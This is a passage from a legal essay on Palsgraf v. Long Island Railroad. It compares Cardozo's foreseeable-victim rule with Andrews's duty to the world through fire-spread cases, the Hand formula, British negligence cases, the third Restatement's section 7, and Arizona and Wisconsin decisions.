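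Andrews concluded only that he could not say "as a matter of law" that Palsgraf's injuries were not the proximate result of the negligence. Nobody had asked for the jury to decide the point as a question of fact. He therefore did not have to hold that every reasonable judge or juror would find proximate cause.

### Foresight after the explosion

Cardozo and Andrews both appealed to what a prudent person would foresee, but they assumed that person had different information. Cardozo asked what the person would foresee while standing beside the guard before the push. A later American test, which limits liability to the risks that made the act careless, uses the same viewpoint. Andrews assumed the person knew about the explosion and asked what would probably happen next.

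Andrews argued that, in fairness, a negligent person should make good every injury that flows from his negligence, and that when the law limits his liability, it does not do so out of "tenderness toward him". A court therefore looks back to the fire or explosion and uses foresight only to decide how far to follow its effects, based on how ordinary the later events were. Whether the guards could have known better has little to do with that decision.

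Andrews's argument is coherent, but its result depends heavily on the event from which the court judges how likely the injury was. Palsgraf's injury is almost unimaginable from the push, likely from the explosion, and nearly certain from the moment the scale begins to tip. Andrews started from "the catastrophe", which is natural enough for explosions, but other accidents have no single catastrophe. Suppose the parcel had damaged a signal, the signal had misdirected a train, and the train had hit a lorry whose cargo then poisoned a well. A court could start from any of these events, and Andrews gave it no way to choose among them.

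### The fire rule and "practical politics"

Andrews admitted that the limit on liability was a choice. He wrote that lawyers use "proximate" to mean that, for reasons of convenience, public policy and rough justice, the law "arbitrarily declines" to follow events beyond a certain point. He called this "practical politics" rather than logic.

Andrews used New York's rule on spreading fires as evidence. The rule began with *Ryan v. New York Central R.R. Co.*, in which fire spread from a railroad woodshed in Syracuse to a house 130 feet away. Hunt imagined fire spreading from house A to B and on to Z, and asked why A's owner should recover if Z's could not. He answered that a burning building will predictably be destroyed, but that the fire's further spread depends on heat, wind and building materials. Yet he conceded that fires often spread.

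Hunt's practical reasons are more convincing. Almost all fires start through somebody's negligence, and "no private fortune would be adequate" to pay for a burned city. Owners can insure their own houses but not their neighbours'. If the careless party had to pay distant owners, their insurers could also sue him for what they had paid out. Hunt added that neighbours of the Harpers, wealthy New York publishers, had apparently never brought a claim against them after a workman threw a lighted match into a vat of camphene and the fire spread.

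The court later settled on a somewhat more generous rule, approving liability in *Hoffman v. King* (1899) for fire damage to the adjoining property but no further. Miller (1915), in *Davies v. D., L. W.R.R. Co*, called this rule "workable, if somewhat arbitrary" and said that the court should keep it but not extend it. The railroad in that case therefore could not escape liability merely because fire might have jumped between two buildings on the same adjoining plot. Cardozo joined the opinion. Cardozo (1928), writing that January in *Moch Co. v Rensselaer Water Co*, described the state's limit on liability for spreading fires as settled "whether wisely or unwisely", and Andrews joined him.

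Other courts drew the line elsewhere. In *Fent v. Toledo, Peoria & Warsaw Railway Co* (1871), an Illinois court asked whether a reasonable person could have anticipated the loss, regardless of how many buildings had burned first. A law review note, *Negligence—Proximate Cause—Spreading Fires*, describes an 1878 Missouri case in which a railroad had to pay for buildings eight miles from the weeds its locomotive had ignited, after the fire had burned for more than a day. Even in New York, the court in *Martin v. New York, Ontario & Western Railway Co* had objected that a property line "neither stops the fire nor carries it forward".

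These cases partly support Andrews. The owner of the second house in a row is plainly a foreseeable victim of a fire in the first, yet New York denied him compensation. Fear of ruinous liability could explain that limit, but a lack of foreseeable danger could not. The cases do not show that foreseeability is unnecessary, however, because a court might require a foreseeable victim and then limit liability further for policy reasons.

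### Candour and predictability

Andrews's test is of very little help to a railroad's lawyer. He wrote that there were "no fixed rules", that courts had little to guide them except common sense, and that the line they drew was "uncertain and wavering". He did not say how much weight each factor carried or what to do when two factors conflicted. Palsgraf's case was relatively easy for him because, once he had started from the explosion, nearly all the factors favored the same result.

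Campbell's *Duty, Fault, and Legal Cause* gives an example of how unstable such decisions can be. In 1931 Wisconsin's highest court said that liability was not limited to natural and probable consequences. Two years later it considered a gas leak that had wrecked a building. The gas had seeped through cracked soil in under two hours, when it would normally have taken at least six. The court decided that a jury might excuse the gas company because the danger had operated in such an unusual way. It continued to cite both decisions with approval.

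Defenders of Andrews reply that Cardozo made a choice of the same kind but presented it as following from the meaning of "a wrong". Open Casebook's teaching text *Proximate Cause* describes duty, too, as a way of limiting liability "through fiat". Campbell thought that a court with Andrews's outlook could have used Cardozo's test and let the jury decide whether there was negligence towards Palsgraf, while a court with the majority's outlook could have ruled against her on proximate cause. Little quotes a federal appeals court that complained in 2002 that judges applying Cardozo's approach list reasons why an injury was unlikely, then simply assert that it was too unlikely to foresee.

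The reply has some force. In *Moch*, Cardozo wrote openly about the "crushing burden" a water company would face if it had to pay for every building that burned when the hydrants failed. In *Palsgraf*, he gave no comparable account of what would happen to railroads if Palsgraf won. But he did give reasons, and his test settles at least one kind of case fairly clearly, since a plaintiff loses if everyone agrees that nothing suggested danger to her. Campbell's suggestion that a jury could have decided otherwise is hard to reconcile with the concession that the parcel looked harmless.

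Andrews's candour also does not make his test easier to predict, because a company that knows judges are making a policy choice still does not know what they will choose. The fire rule suggests a remedy, since judges who admitted it was somewhat arbitrary could still apply it with a map of who owned what. Andrews could have combined his duty to the world with firm limits of this sort. His test is unpredictable largely because he preferred to make "a rule in each case".

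The two theories also produce different results less often than the debate over them might suggest. The table assumes that the guards' push was careless. The last victim in it is someone a mile away who is startled by the noise and falls.

| Victim | Cardozo's rule | Andrews's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel's owner, for its broken contents | Recovers if the guards wronged him, which Cardozo doubted | Recovers |
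| A passenger whose foot the parcel crushes | Probably recovers, because a falling parcel visibly endangers anyone beneath it, though Cardozo said this one threatened only property | Recovers |
| A bystander next to the blast | Probably recovers if the falling parcel visibly endangered him. Cardozo assumed, without deciding, that liability would then cover surprising injuries. Otherwise he loses | Recovers, because the injury follows directly from the explosion |
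| Mrs. Palsgraf | Loses, because nothing suggested danger to her and the guards did her no wrong | Keeps the jury's award, because a court cannot rule out proximate cause as a matter of law |
| A person hurt a mile away | Loses, because the guards did him no wrong | Almost certainly loses. The guards breached a duty to him, but his injury is too remote |

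## How the group of foreseeable victims is drawn

Cardozo's rule gives a clear answer about Palsgraf largely because her side conceded that the parcel looked harmless. In a closer case, a court applying the rule has to make three choices before it can say whether the defendant should have foreseen the victim. It must decide how to describe the victim, since "Helen Palsgraf", "a waiting passenger" and "someone on the platform" can all describe the same woman. It must also decide how likely the harm had to be, and whether to consider the risk to the victim alone or combine it with the risks to other people.

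### Describing the victim

Nobody at East New York could have predicted that Helen Palsgraf specifically would get hurt. If negligence required foresight that exact, almost no one would be liable, because careless drivers rarely know whom they are about to hit. But anyone could foresee that a parcel falling beside a train might hit a passenger, and Palsgraf was a passenger. If being a passenger is enough to make her a foreseeable victim, she wins under Cardozo's own rule.

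Cardozo's description was somewhere in between. In his opinion for the New York Court of Appeals, he wrote that nothing had given notice of peril "to persons thus removed", meaning people as far away as he believed Palsgraf was. He counted her position but not her ticket or destination. It is sensible to include a feature in the description if a careful observer could know about it and it changes the danger he would see. The danger from a falling parcel depends on a person's distance from it, not on whether she is travelling to Rockaway Beach. "A passenger" is too broad because it covers both people directly under the parcel and people well away from it, and a guard could tell them apart.

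The principle does not always produce a single answer. Philosophers of probability call the general difficulty the reference class problem. The probability we assign to an event depends on the class we put it in, and every person belongs to many classes. A guard who glances at a platform sees only that there are people on it, while one who looks properly sees where each of them is standing. How finely he has to sort them depends on how carefully he ought to look, which is already a question about reasonable care.

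Scholars also disagree about how specifically to describe the people owed a duty. Golanski (2012) reports in *A New Look at Duty in Tort Law* that Goldberg and Zipursky think a defendant owes care to individuals "specifically resembling the plaintiff", while Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating think he owes it to anyone he may foreseeably harm. Esper and Keating object to judges tailoring the duty to the details of each case, but Golanski thinks such rulings are sometimes appropriate.

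The best-known British answer came four years after *Palsgraf*, in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. Mrs Donoghue drank a bottle of ginger beer that a friend had bought for her and claimed it had a dead snail in it. She had no contract with the manufacturer, who had no way of knowing that she existed. Lord Atkin said that we must take reasonable care not to injure our neighbours, and that a neighbour is someone "so closely and directly affected by my act" that I ought to have them in mind when I act.

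It was enough for the manufacturer to have Mrs Donoghue in mind as "whoever drinks this". That description rightly covers a customer's friend as well as the customer, because contaminated ginger beer is equally dangerous to both. Lord Atkin's words "closely and directly" also suggest that foreseeing harm to someone may not be enough to make her a neighbour, but they do not specify how close she has to be.

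### How likely the harm must be

Cardozo wrote that an act must have had "possibilities of danger so many and apparent" that the plaintiff was entitled to protection against it. He did not specify how probable the harm must be, and a fixed probability would not work well because the severity of the harm also matters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone is alarming, even though the same chance of scratching a suitcase hardly matters.

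Judge Learned Hand proposed a more flexible test in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether its owner had been careless to leave it unattended. Hand compared three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). A person fails to take reasonable care if

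B < P × L,

that is, if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. Lawyers call this the Hand formula. If a $100 fence would prevent a 1% chance of a $20,000 injury, the expected loss is $200 and the owner should put up the fence.

The Hand formula is useful here because applying it requires deciding whose losses go into L. Hand treated a drifting barge as a danger to the vessels around it generally and did not calculate the risk to each one separately. People object to the formula because it puts a price on injuries and gives the defendant's money the same weight as the plaintiff's body. Courts also seldom have the numbers they would need to apply it.

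### A sixty-cent precaution

Suppose that handling a parcel more carefully would cost a railroad 60 cents in delay and remove all the risks involved.

| Who is at risk | Chance of harm | Size of loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel's owner | 5% | $10 | $0.50 |
| Each of forty bystanders | 1 in 10 million | $100,000 | $0.01 |
| The forty bystanders together | | | $0.40 |
| Everyone | | | $0.90 |

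If a court adds up all the risks, the guard is careless, because the total expected loss of 90 cents is more than the 60-cent cost of the precaution. If it compares each person's risk with that cost separately, he is not careless towards anyone, because the owner's expected loss is 50 cents and each bystander's is 1 cent. Even the bystanders' combined risk would not justify the precaution.

A judge who followed Cardozo and considered the risk to each person separately would have to dismiss every claim, including the owner's, even though the precaution was worth more than it cost. Under Andrews's approach, the judge could add up the risks, find the guard careless and go on to proximate cause.

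Cardozo probably did not intend this. His speeding driver may expose each of a thousand pedestrians to only a small chance of injury, and the burden of slowing down might outweigh the risk to any one of them. Cardozo still thought the driver wronged the other travellers. He also wrote that the relevant risk was one "to another or to others within the range of apprehension", which seems to let a court combine the risks to people who face the same visible danger.

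But counting people together fits badly with Cardozo's argument about the valise, in which he insisted that a person's claim to safety cannot grow because of what the guard does to somebody else. With 61 bystanders instead of 40, their combined expected loss would be 61 cents, and the guard would be careless towards them as a group. Each bystander would gain a claim because more strangers were standing nearby, even though none would be in more danger than before.

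Cardozo's defenders could answer that a crowd changes what the guard ought to do. Once he ought to take the precaution for everyone's sake, each person in the crowd can complain if he does not. This is plausible, but Andrews could make the same argument about the parcel's owner, whose 50 cents also helps to show that the guard should have been careful. Cardozo's defenders therefore need a reason to group the bystanders together without including the owner. The most promising reason is that the bystanders all face the same kind of harm from the same source.

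A court could instead divide the cost of the precaution among the people it protects. Split equally among 41 people, 60 cents comes to about 1.5 cents each. The owner's expected loss is far more than that and each bystander's is slightly less, so the guard would be careless towards the owner but not towards the bystanders, much as Cardozo was willing to assume in Palsgraf's case. But if the shares are proportional to people's risks, the owner's is about 33 cents and each bystander's is about two-thirds of a cent, and the guard is careless towards all of them. Cardozo gives no reason in his opinion to prefer either division.

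He might have rejected the table altogether, arguing that a one-in-ten-million chance is not "apparent" and should count as zero. The total would then be only 50 cents, and the guard would not be careless even on Andrews's view. A finding of negligence can therefore depend on whether the court ignores very small risks, and this matters much more when an act spreads such a risk over billions of people.

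### The fishwife and the telephonist

Two British decisions show how these choices work in practice. In *Bourhill v Young* (1942), decided by the House of Lords, the plaintiff was an Edinburgh fishwife who had just got off a tram. While she was lifting her basket from the far side of the tram, a motorcyclist named John Young sped past, hit a car and died. She was 45 to 50 feet from the collision and did not see it, but the noise gave her a severe nervous shock. She was eight months pregnant, and her child was stillborn. The trial judge accepted that the shock had kept her from working for some time, but not that it had caused the stillbirth.

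She sued Young's estate and lost. Lord Thankerton asked whether she had been in the "area of potential danger" that Young should have contemplated, and decided she had not. Lord Russell thought it too broad to say that a driver owes care to everyone using the road, since that would include people already well past him and travelling in the opposite direction. Like Cardozo, both judges described the victim by where she was.

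Even so, whether she was close enough depended on how much risk was enough. The senior Scottish judge who had dissented in the court below thought the motorcycle or flying glass could have hit her where she was. Lord Thankerton considered that chance too remote for Young to have had to think about it.

Lord Wright also suggested that the fishwife's pregnancy might have made her unusually vulnerable, and thought that a defendant's duty should generally depend on how a person of normal susceptibility would react. If a haemophiliac joins a crowd and bleeds to death because somebody brushed against him, that person is not liable. A blind or deaf man has no claim against a careful driver who could not have known about his disability. Otherwise, Lord Wright thought, people would become insurers of everyone's hidden weaknesses. He accepted the old rule that a wrongdoer must take his victim as he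 finds him, but thought it applied only after the victim had shown that he was wronged.

A defendant who knows about the weakness, however, may have to take more care. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council*, decided by the House of Lords, a council garage hand who was already practically blind in one eye lost the sight of the other at work. The council knew of his condition but had not given him goggles. He won, although the judges did not think the council had to give goggles to every man doing the same work. A flying chip was no more likely to hit him than anyone else, but it could blind him completely, so Hand's L was much larger for him even though P was the same.

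In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (House of Lords, decided 1964, reported 1965), the defendant knew nothing about the plaintiff. *The Haley Judgment* (1964), an account in St. Dunstan's Review, a magazine for blinded war veterans, gives the facts. John Haley, a blind telephonist, was walking to his bus in south-east London in 1956. Workmen digging a trench had laid a long-handled hammer across the pavement as a warning. Haley's white stick passed over it, and he fell. He later lost his hearing and, as a result, his job.

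In *Haley v. London Electricity Board*, the board argued that it owed care only to ordinary able-bodied pedestrians unless it had specific notice of someone else, according to CaseMine's online summary of the case. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal ruled for the board, but all five Law Lords ruled for Haley. Lord Reid noted that about one person in 500 was on the register of blind people, and he refused to set a "hard and fast rule" limiting the kinds of pedestrian the board had to consider. The Post Office already used light fences, about two feet high, that would have protected a blind person at little cost.

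Haley needed the narrower description to win, because the hammer was an adequate warning for "a pedestrian" but a trap for "a blind pedestrian". Palsgraf needed a broader description than Cardozo allowed. So neither broad nor narrow descriptions always favour the injured person, and a judge cannot avoid the problem by generally preferring one kind.

The proportion of blind people mattered because the workmen left the hammer in the way of everyone who came by. The chance that any one passer-by was blind may have been only 1 in 500. But if blind people had used the pavement in proportion to their numbers, there would have been about a 63% chance of at least one among 500 passers-by. The real figure was probably lower, since some blind people seldom went out or went with an escort. Still, Lord Reid's statistic is much stronger evidence about pedestrians as a group than about any one of them.

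*Haley* does not really contradict Lord Wright's remark about blind people in traffic. According to CaseMine's summary, the judges distinguished *Bourhill* because blindness, unlike some rare weaknesses, is foreseeable in city streets. The burden of taking precautions also differs, since a driver would have to drive very slowly to allow for every pedestrian who might be deaf, while the board needed only a small fence.

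Jacobus tenBroek, a blind law professor, argued in *The Right to Live in the World* (1966) that disabled people must be entitled to use streets and pavements if they are to take part in the life of the community. He thought that public attitudes often kept them at home more than their physical limitations did. If so, a rule based only on how many blind people use a street could reinforce itself, because dangerous pavements keep them indoors and their absence makes accidents seem less foreseeable. Treating them as entitled to use the street avoids this problem, but then foreseeability is no longer purely a matter of prediction.

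### Rescuers

Seven years before *Palsgraf*, Cardozo wrote the leading American opinion on rescuers. In *Wagner v. International Railway* (1921), a man fell from a moving electric railway car. His cousin went back along the trestle in the dark to look for him, and fell too. Cardozo wrote that "danger invites rescue" and that a wrong to the person in peril is also a wrong to the rescuer. The railway might not have foreseen that anyone would come to help, but it was "accountable as if" it had.

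That sentence has two possible readings. Cardozo may have meant that people help others in danger so regularly that a careful person should expect it, even if he cannot say who will come. In that case rescuers are foreseeable victims in the ordinary sense. But "as if" suggests a legal fiction, in which the court treats an unforeseen person as foreseen because it would be unjust to deny his claim. On this reading, Cardozo was willing to extend the group for reasons other than foreseeable danger, which raises the question of why he did not extend it to Palsgraf.

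In the House of Lords, Lord Wright accepted the simpler explanation, citing *Wagner* and a 1935 English case, *Haynes v Harwood*. In *Haynes*, a police constable was hurt stopping runaway horses in a street full of children, and the trial judge held that anyone who leaves horses unattended must expect people to try to stop them. The horses had not run anyone over, so the constable's claim could not have depended on an injury to someone else.

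In *Videan v British Transport Commission* (1963), the English Court of Appeal went further. It held that a railway owed no duty of care to a small child who had strayed onto the line, because nobody could have foreseen him there, but did owe one to the stationmaster who died saving him. The court could treat the rescuer as foreseeable and the child as unforeseeable only by describing the events very generally, as an emergency on the line and a railwayman who responds to it. Describing Palsgraf in similarly general terms, as a passenger hurt by a parcel that the guards mishandled, would have helped her considerably.

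The doctrine makes a person's conduct matter as well as her position. Suppose the parcel had crushed the foot of someone beside the train, and a woman standing next to Palsgraf had run to help and been burned in the explosion. If the guards' carelessness had visibly endangered the person with the crushed foot, the rescuer would have a good claim, but Palsgraf, who stayed where she was, would still have none.

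### People not yet born or conceived

The duty to the world that Andrews described in his *Palsgraf* dissent did not extend to everyone. He wrote that an unborn child "may not demand immunity from personal harm", citing *Drobner v. Peters* (1921), in which the same court, the New York Court of Appeals, had refused to let a child sue for injuries suffered before birth. The court reversed its position in *Woods v. Lancet* (1951), allowing a child to sue for an injury suffered late in his mother's pregnancy. Courts had mainly worried about whether a fetus was legally a separate person and how to prove what had caused the injury. Foresight was less of an obstacle, since everyone knows that some of the people around them are pregnant.

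It is less obvious that a person can be careless towards someone who has not been conceived. In *Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital* (1977), a hospital had given a thirteen-year-old girl transfusions of incompatible blood. The effects remained in her body and injured the daughter she had about eight years later. The Illinois Supreme Court allowed the daughter to sue. New York's highest court refused a similar claim in *Albala v. City of New York* (1981), where doctors had perforated a woman's uterus during an abortion and she later gave birth to a child with brain damage. The court did not think foreseeability was enough to create a duty. It saw no manageable way to limit liability, and feared that doctors would have to weigh a patient's interests against those of children she might later have. In *Enright v. Eli Lilly* (1991), the same court rejected a claim by the granddaughter of a woman who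 had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy.

*Renslow* fits better with Cardozo's rule. A hospital can foresee that a girl may one day have children and that giving her the wrong blood may harm them, though it cannot know their names. The manufacturer in *Donoghue* could likewise foresee that people would drink its ginger beer without knowing who they would be. It would be strange to rule out all liability for conduct before a child's conception because, as a federal appeals court noted in *Jorgensen v. Meade Johnson Laboratories* (1973), a baby poisoned by defective food would then have no claim if the manufacturer had made the food before the baby was conceived.

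The New York courts' fear of claims from generation after generation is reasonable, but it is a reason to limit liability even when the victims are foreseeable. It does not show that the children were unforeseeable.

In Britain, the Congenital Disabilities (Civil Liability) Act 1976 lets a child sue over some injuries to a parent that happened before conception, but the claim generally depends on whether the defendant was, or could have been, liable to the parent. The child's right therefore rests partly on a breach of duty to someone else, and Cardozo's theory would not allow such a claim without legislation.

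These claims differ from a complaint that the child should never have been born. In *McKay v Essex Area Health Authority* (1982), the English Court of Appeal struck out a child's claim that a doctor should have advised her mother to have an abortion. With that advice, the child might never have been born, whereas the daughter in *Renslow* could have been born healthy.

### The other "zone of danger"

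In discussions of *Palsgraf*, the "zone of danger" means the people whom an act foreseeably puts at risk. American lawyers also use the phrase for a separate rule about emotional harm. Under that rule, a person who suffers shock or distress without a physical impact can recover only if the defendant's carelessness put her in immediate danger of physical harm. The United States Supreme Court adopted this rule for railroad workers' claims under federal law in *Consolidated Rail Corp. v. Gottshall* (1994).

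British judges had considered a similar limit much earlier. In *Dulieu v White* (1901), Mr Justice Kennedy said that a shock must come from "a reasonable fear of immediate personal injury to oneself". The Edinburgh fishwife expressly said that she had felt no such fear, so the House of Lords could have rejected her claim on that ground, but it left the question open. Lord Wright was inclined to think Kennedy's limit too rigid, while Lord Russell preferred the view of a judge who had supported it in dissent in a later case. Both still agreed that Young had owed her no duty, because that depended on whether he could reasonably have foreseen injury to her, not on what she had feared.

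In *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), a California case, a car killed a small girl in front of her mother and sister. The trial court dismissed the mother's claim for emotional harm because she had been outside the zone of danger, but allowed the sister's because she had been closer to the car. The state's supreme court thought this distinction made little sense. A driver can easily foresee that a small child's mother may be nearby and that watching the child die could make her ill. In that sense the mother was a foreseeable victim, although the car never threatened to hit her.

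Palsgraf's case was almost the reverse, since the scale hit her although she was not a foreseeable victim. The emotional-harm rule does not explain why she lost, despite her stammer, because it applies only where there has been no physical impact.

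## What courts made of the two opinions

American courts never settled on either opinion. In *Palsgraf Revisited*, 25 years after the decision, Prosser complained that later cases were still in "disagreement and confusion", even when judges cited *Palsgraf*. Two later attempts to determine which opinion most states had followed seem to contradict each other.

### Posner's count and Cardi's

Posner wrote in 1990 that Cardozo's rule against liability to unforeseeable victims had spread to some other states but was still the minority rule. He thought most states used a looser test of proximate cause, like Andrews's. Cardi (2011), in *The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf*, surveyed American jurisdictions and found that most treat the foreseeability of the victim as part of duty, as Cardozo did, but most also leave it to the jury, as Andrews preferred.

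If these are both majorities of the same group of jurisdictions, some jurisdictions must do both. Although duty is normally a question for the judge, a judge can rule that a railroad owes care to everyone its guards foreseeably endanger, and then ask the jury whether the plaintiff was one of those people.

Posner and Cardi were probably measuring different things. Posner asked whether states had adopted a rule that bars unforeseeable victims from recovering, while Cardi asked which element of negligence the victim's foreseeability belongs to and whether the judge or the jury decides it. A state that tells juries to consider the victim's foreseeability as part of duty agrees with Cardozo about the element, but its juries may decide cases much as Andrews would have.

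The law may also have changed in the twenty-one years between the two counts, but that is unlikely to explain all of the difference. The Arizona Supreme Court has cited the 1984 edition of Prosser's textbook, published six years before Posner wrote, as discussing how most jurisdictions had adopted foreseeability to determine duty. Neither count measures how often unforeseeable victims lose, which depends on how juries decide the question when it reaches them.

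### Who decides whether a victim was foreseeable

A defendant who thinks he owed no duty can ask for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case before trial because the important facts are not in dispute and the law favours one side. If the judge agrees, no jury hears the plaintiff's case. In *Shannon E. Tesar v. Brett R. Anderson*, a Wisconsin appeals court described the effect of a no-duty ruling: "Breach, cause and damage immaterial. End of lawsuit."

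Gould (2022), a retired justice of the Arizona Supreme Court, uses *Palsgraf* to illustrate the tension between limiting liability through duty and limiting it through causation. Breach and causation usually go to the jury, and a judge can decide breach or proximate cause only if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff.

Suppose a judge thinks a careful guard would probably not have seen any danger to a particular passenger, but accepts that reasonable people could disagree. She can rule for the railroad if foreseeability is a question of duty, which judges decide, but she has to leave it to the jury if it is a question of proximate cause. The railroad then faces the cost and uncertainty of a trial, and has more reason to settle.

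In *Purging Foreseeability* (2005), Cardi objected to judges using duty in this way. He argued that a judge who finds no duty because the danger was unforeseeable is really deciding that the defendant behaved reasonably, which is the jury's job, and that a judge who finds no duty because the victim was unforeseeable is really deciding proximate cause. In both cases the judge avoids having to ask what a reasonable jury could conclude. Hylton believes Cardozo intended this transfer of power from jury to judge.

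Cardi also thought that foreseeability was too vague to constrain judges and could hide their actual reasons. He mentioned a law professor who taught that courts might as well call it "strawberry shortcake". Disputes over how to describe a victim show that the term is vague, but it is just as vague when a jury applies it. Cardi's point about jurors' authority is stronger. If a case depends on what an ordinary careful person would have noticed on a railway platform, there is no obvious reason to think a judge knows better than a jury.

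### From the first Restatement to the third

The American Law Institute, a private organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements, which summarise areas of American law and recommend how to state the rules. Courts often follow them but don't have to.

The first Restatement of Torts adopted Cardozo's view. Its advisers debated the issue "long and vigorously", according to *Palsgraf Revisited*, and approved the case by a narrow margin. In a well-known story, Cardozo's opinion grew out of a discussion of the Restatement that he had attended. If that is true, the American Law Institute's approval was not entirely independent.

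The second Restatement kept to Cardozo's approach. Malchow explains in *Wisconsin's Law of Negligence is Inherently Incompatible with the Restatement* that the Restatement allowed liability only if the defendant could foresee harm to the plaintiff, or to a class of people that included her, and if the harm she suffered came from a foreseeable risk.

The Institute changed its position in the third Restatement. Under section 7, whose draft it preliminarily approved in 2002, a person ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care when his conduct creates a risk of physical harm. A court can make an exception for a class of cases, but it should give a reason of principle or policy. It should not find that there was no duty merely because the danger in the case before it was unforeseeable. A comment on the section allows a judge to end such a case by ruling that no reasonable person could find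 a breach.

The duty in section 7 of the third Restatement is close to Andrews's duty to the world. The guards' push created a risk to Palsgraf, even though nobody could see it, so under section 7 the railroad would have owed her a duty of care. She would probably still have lost, because the Restatement also limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. Because the parcel admittedly looked harmless, an explosion was not one of those risks, and a judge could have dismissed her claim on that ground.

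The third Restatement therefore combines Andrews's view of duty with Cardozo's method of judging danger from the moment before the push. This avoids an awkward result of Cardozo's scheme, under which a woman beside the train might have recovered for her burns when Palsgraf could not. Under the new rule, the explosion is outside the relevant risks for both women, so neither recovers.

Cardi thought section 7 would move the victim's foreseeability into proximate cause, and one of his examples helps explain why it could not move into breach instead. Two friends drink the same amount and pass out while driving home. One knocks down a mailbox, and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. Cardi considered them equally negligent, because breach depends on the harm a driver might foreseeably have done, not on the harm he actually did. A jury can therefore decide that the guards were careless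 without considering Mrs. Palsgraf, so her position can matter only under another element of negligence.

### Pills in Arizona

In *Gipson v. Kasey* (2007), the Arizona Supreme Court held that courts should not consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. Larry Kasey had brought whiskey and prescription painkillers containing oxycodone to a restaurant's staff party. He gave eight pills to Sandy Watters without telling her that combining them with alcohol was dangerous. Her boyfriend, Nathan Followill, took the pills from her, and she found him dead the next morning. Followill's mother sued. The trial judge granted Kasey summary judgment, ruling that he owed Followill no duty and had not proximately caused his death.

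An appeals court reversed, partly because harm to Followill was foreseeable. The Arizona Supreme Court agreed that Kasey had owed a duty but rejected foreseeability as a reason for it. Citing Cardi, it held that whether a particular person's injury was foreseeable depends on the facts of the case, and that judges could undermine the jury by deciding that question as part of duty. It based Kasey's duty on state laws against giving prescription drugs to people without a prescription.

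Followill would probably have counted as a foreseeable victim even under Cardozo's rule. Kasey knew that Watters was dating Followill and that Followill wanted pills, because Kasey had earlier refused to give him any, thinking him "too stupid and immature". A concurring judge was inclined to prefer section 7 but said that it would have produced the same result.

In 2018 the same court ruled that an employer had owed no duty to a man who had died of mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos. His family said that his father had carried asbestos fibres home from work on his clothes. The son had no special relationship with the employer, the family had pointed to no statute that created a duty, and since *Gipson* they could not base a duty on the danger to him having been foreseeable. The Arizona judges observed that courts in some other states had recognised a duty in such cases by relying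 on foreseeability.

Removing foreseeability from duty had therefore made it harder for this family to sue, although reformers usually expect the change to send more cases to juries. The result depended on what Arizona used instead of foreseeability. Under section 7, the employer would have had to show why the law should excuse it from a duty. The court declined to adopt the section, partly because a claim that a defendant injured someone is also a claim that the defendant created a risk, so courts would presume a duty in nearly every case. Arizona still requires the plaintiff to establish that the defendant owed a duty.

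### An exploding tank in Wisconsin

Wisconsin is one of only two states that have explicitly adopted Andrews's dissent, according to Malchow. Justice Crooks (2009), writing for the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *Behrendt v. Gulf Underwriters Insurance*, applied it to a case in which a tank exploded at an oil-change shop in 2004 and injured a shop employee, Kenneth Behrendt. Workers at Silvan Industries, which made pressurised tanks, had built the tank from scrap metal as a favour to the shop's owner. Silvan let its employees do private jobs but barred them from making pressurised tanks. The owner later had the tank's holes plugged and a fitting added so that air pressure could empty it. Behrendt sued Silvan for negligence over its policy on private jobs.

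Behrendt lost in all three courts, each time for a different reason. The trial judge relied on public policy, partly because the injury was too remote from any carelessness. The court of appeals held that Silvan had owed Behrendt no duty because nobody could have foreseen the accident. The state supreme court disagreed, since everyone in Wisconsin has a duty to take ordinary care. But it held that no reasonable jury could find that Silvan had breached that duty, because its policy had created no foreseeable risk of such an accident.

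*Behrendt* is good evidence that judges can still end weak cases without trial after they give up Cardozo's idea of duty. But it doesn't really test his disagreement with Andrews, because the court found that Silvan had not been careless towards anyone.

In a harder case like Palsgraf's, Wisconsin judges can consider six policy factors, including whether the harm was "highly extraordinary" and whether liability would have any sensible stopping point. They can deny compensation on any one of these factors, even when the plaintiff has proved duty, breach, causation and damage. Malchow calls the system "simple, elegant, and honest" but acknowledges that it gives judges wide discretion. So adopting Andrews's view of duty does not necessarily transfer power to juries. A Wisconsin judge could excuse the railroad in *Palsgraf* by ruling the injury too remote or too extraordinary.

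Wisconsin's lower courts have not fully adopted the change either. In *Tesar*, a year after *Behrendt*, the appeals court still wrote that there is no duty when the damage is unforeseeable, and it noted that neither side had cited *Behrendt*.

### The dispute over section 7

Supporters of Cardozo's view think the third Restatement has removed something essential. Ernest Weinrib, a Canadian legal theorist, argued in 2001 that a plaintiff's right and a defendant's duty are two sides of one relationship, and that a court must identify both before it can find that one person wronged another. He criticised a draft of the Restatement for reducing duty to a reason for exempting some defendants, and thought that courts would effectively end *Palsgraf*'s authority if they accepted it.

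Owen argued in *Figuring Foreseeability* (2009) that we can blame people for harming someone only if they could have understood, before choosing to act, that their action might cause that kind of harm to that kind of person. On this view, foreseeability is part of what makes an act wrongful, so Owen objected to the Restatement "boldly casting it out" of duty. He admitted that the concept gives judges little guidance, but he thought it too important to marginalise for that reason.

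Owen's argument shows that foreseeability has to matter somewhere, but not that it has to matter under duty. The third Restatement uses foreseeability to define negligence, and it limits the harms a defendant must pay for according to the risks that made his conduct careless. A person who could not have foreseen any harm is therefore still not liable. Weinrib's objection is harder to answer in this way. If Palsgraf loses on proximate cause, the court implies that the guards may have wronged her but need not pay, whereas Cardozo held that they had not wronged her at all.

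Goldberg and Zipursky, writing about the same draft, accepted that courts' treatment of duty was a "mess" but wanted to tidy it up and keep it. They traced section 7 to the old suspicion that duty is only a label for policy decisions, and denied that the section accurately restated the law. Cardi's survey supports that denial, because it found that most jurisdictions still treat the victim's foreseeability as a question of duty. Cardi had called the section "subtly revolutionary" and suspected that many of the Institute's members did not realise how much it would change.

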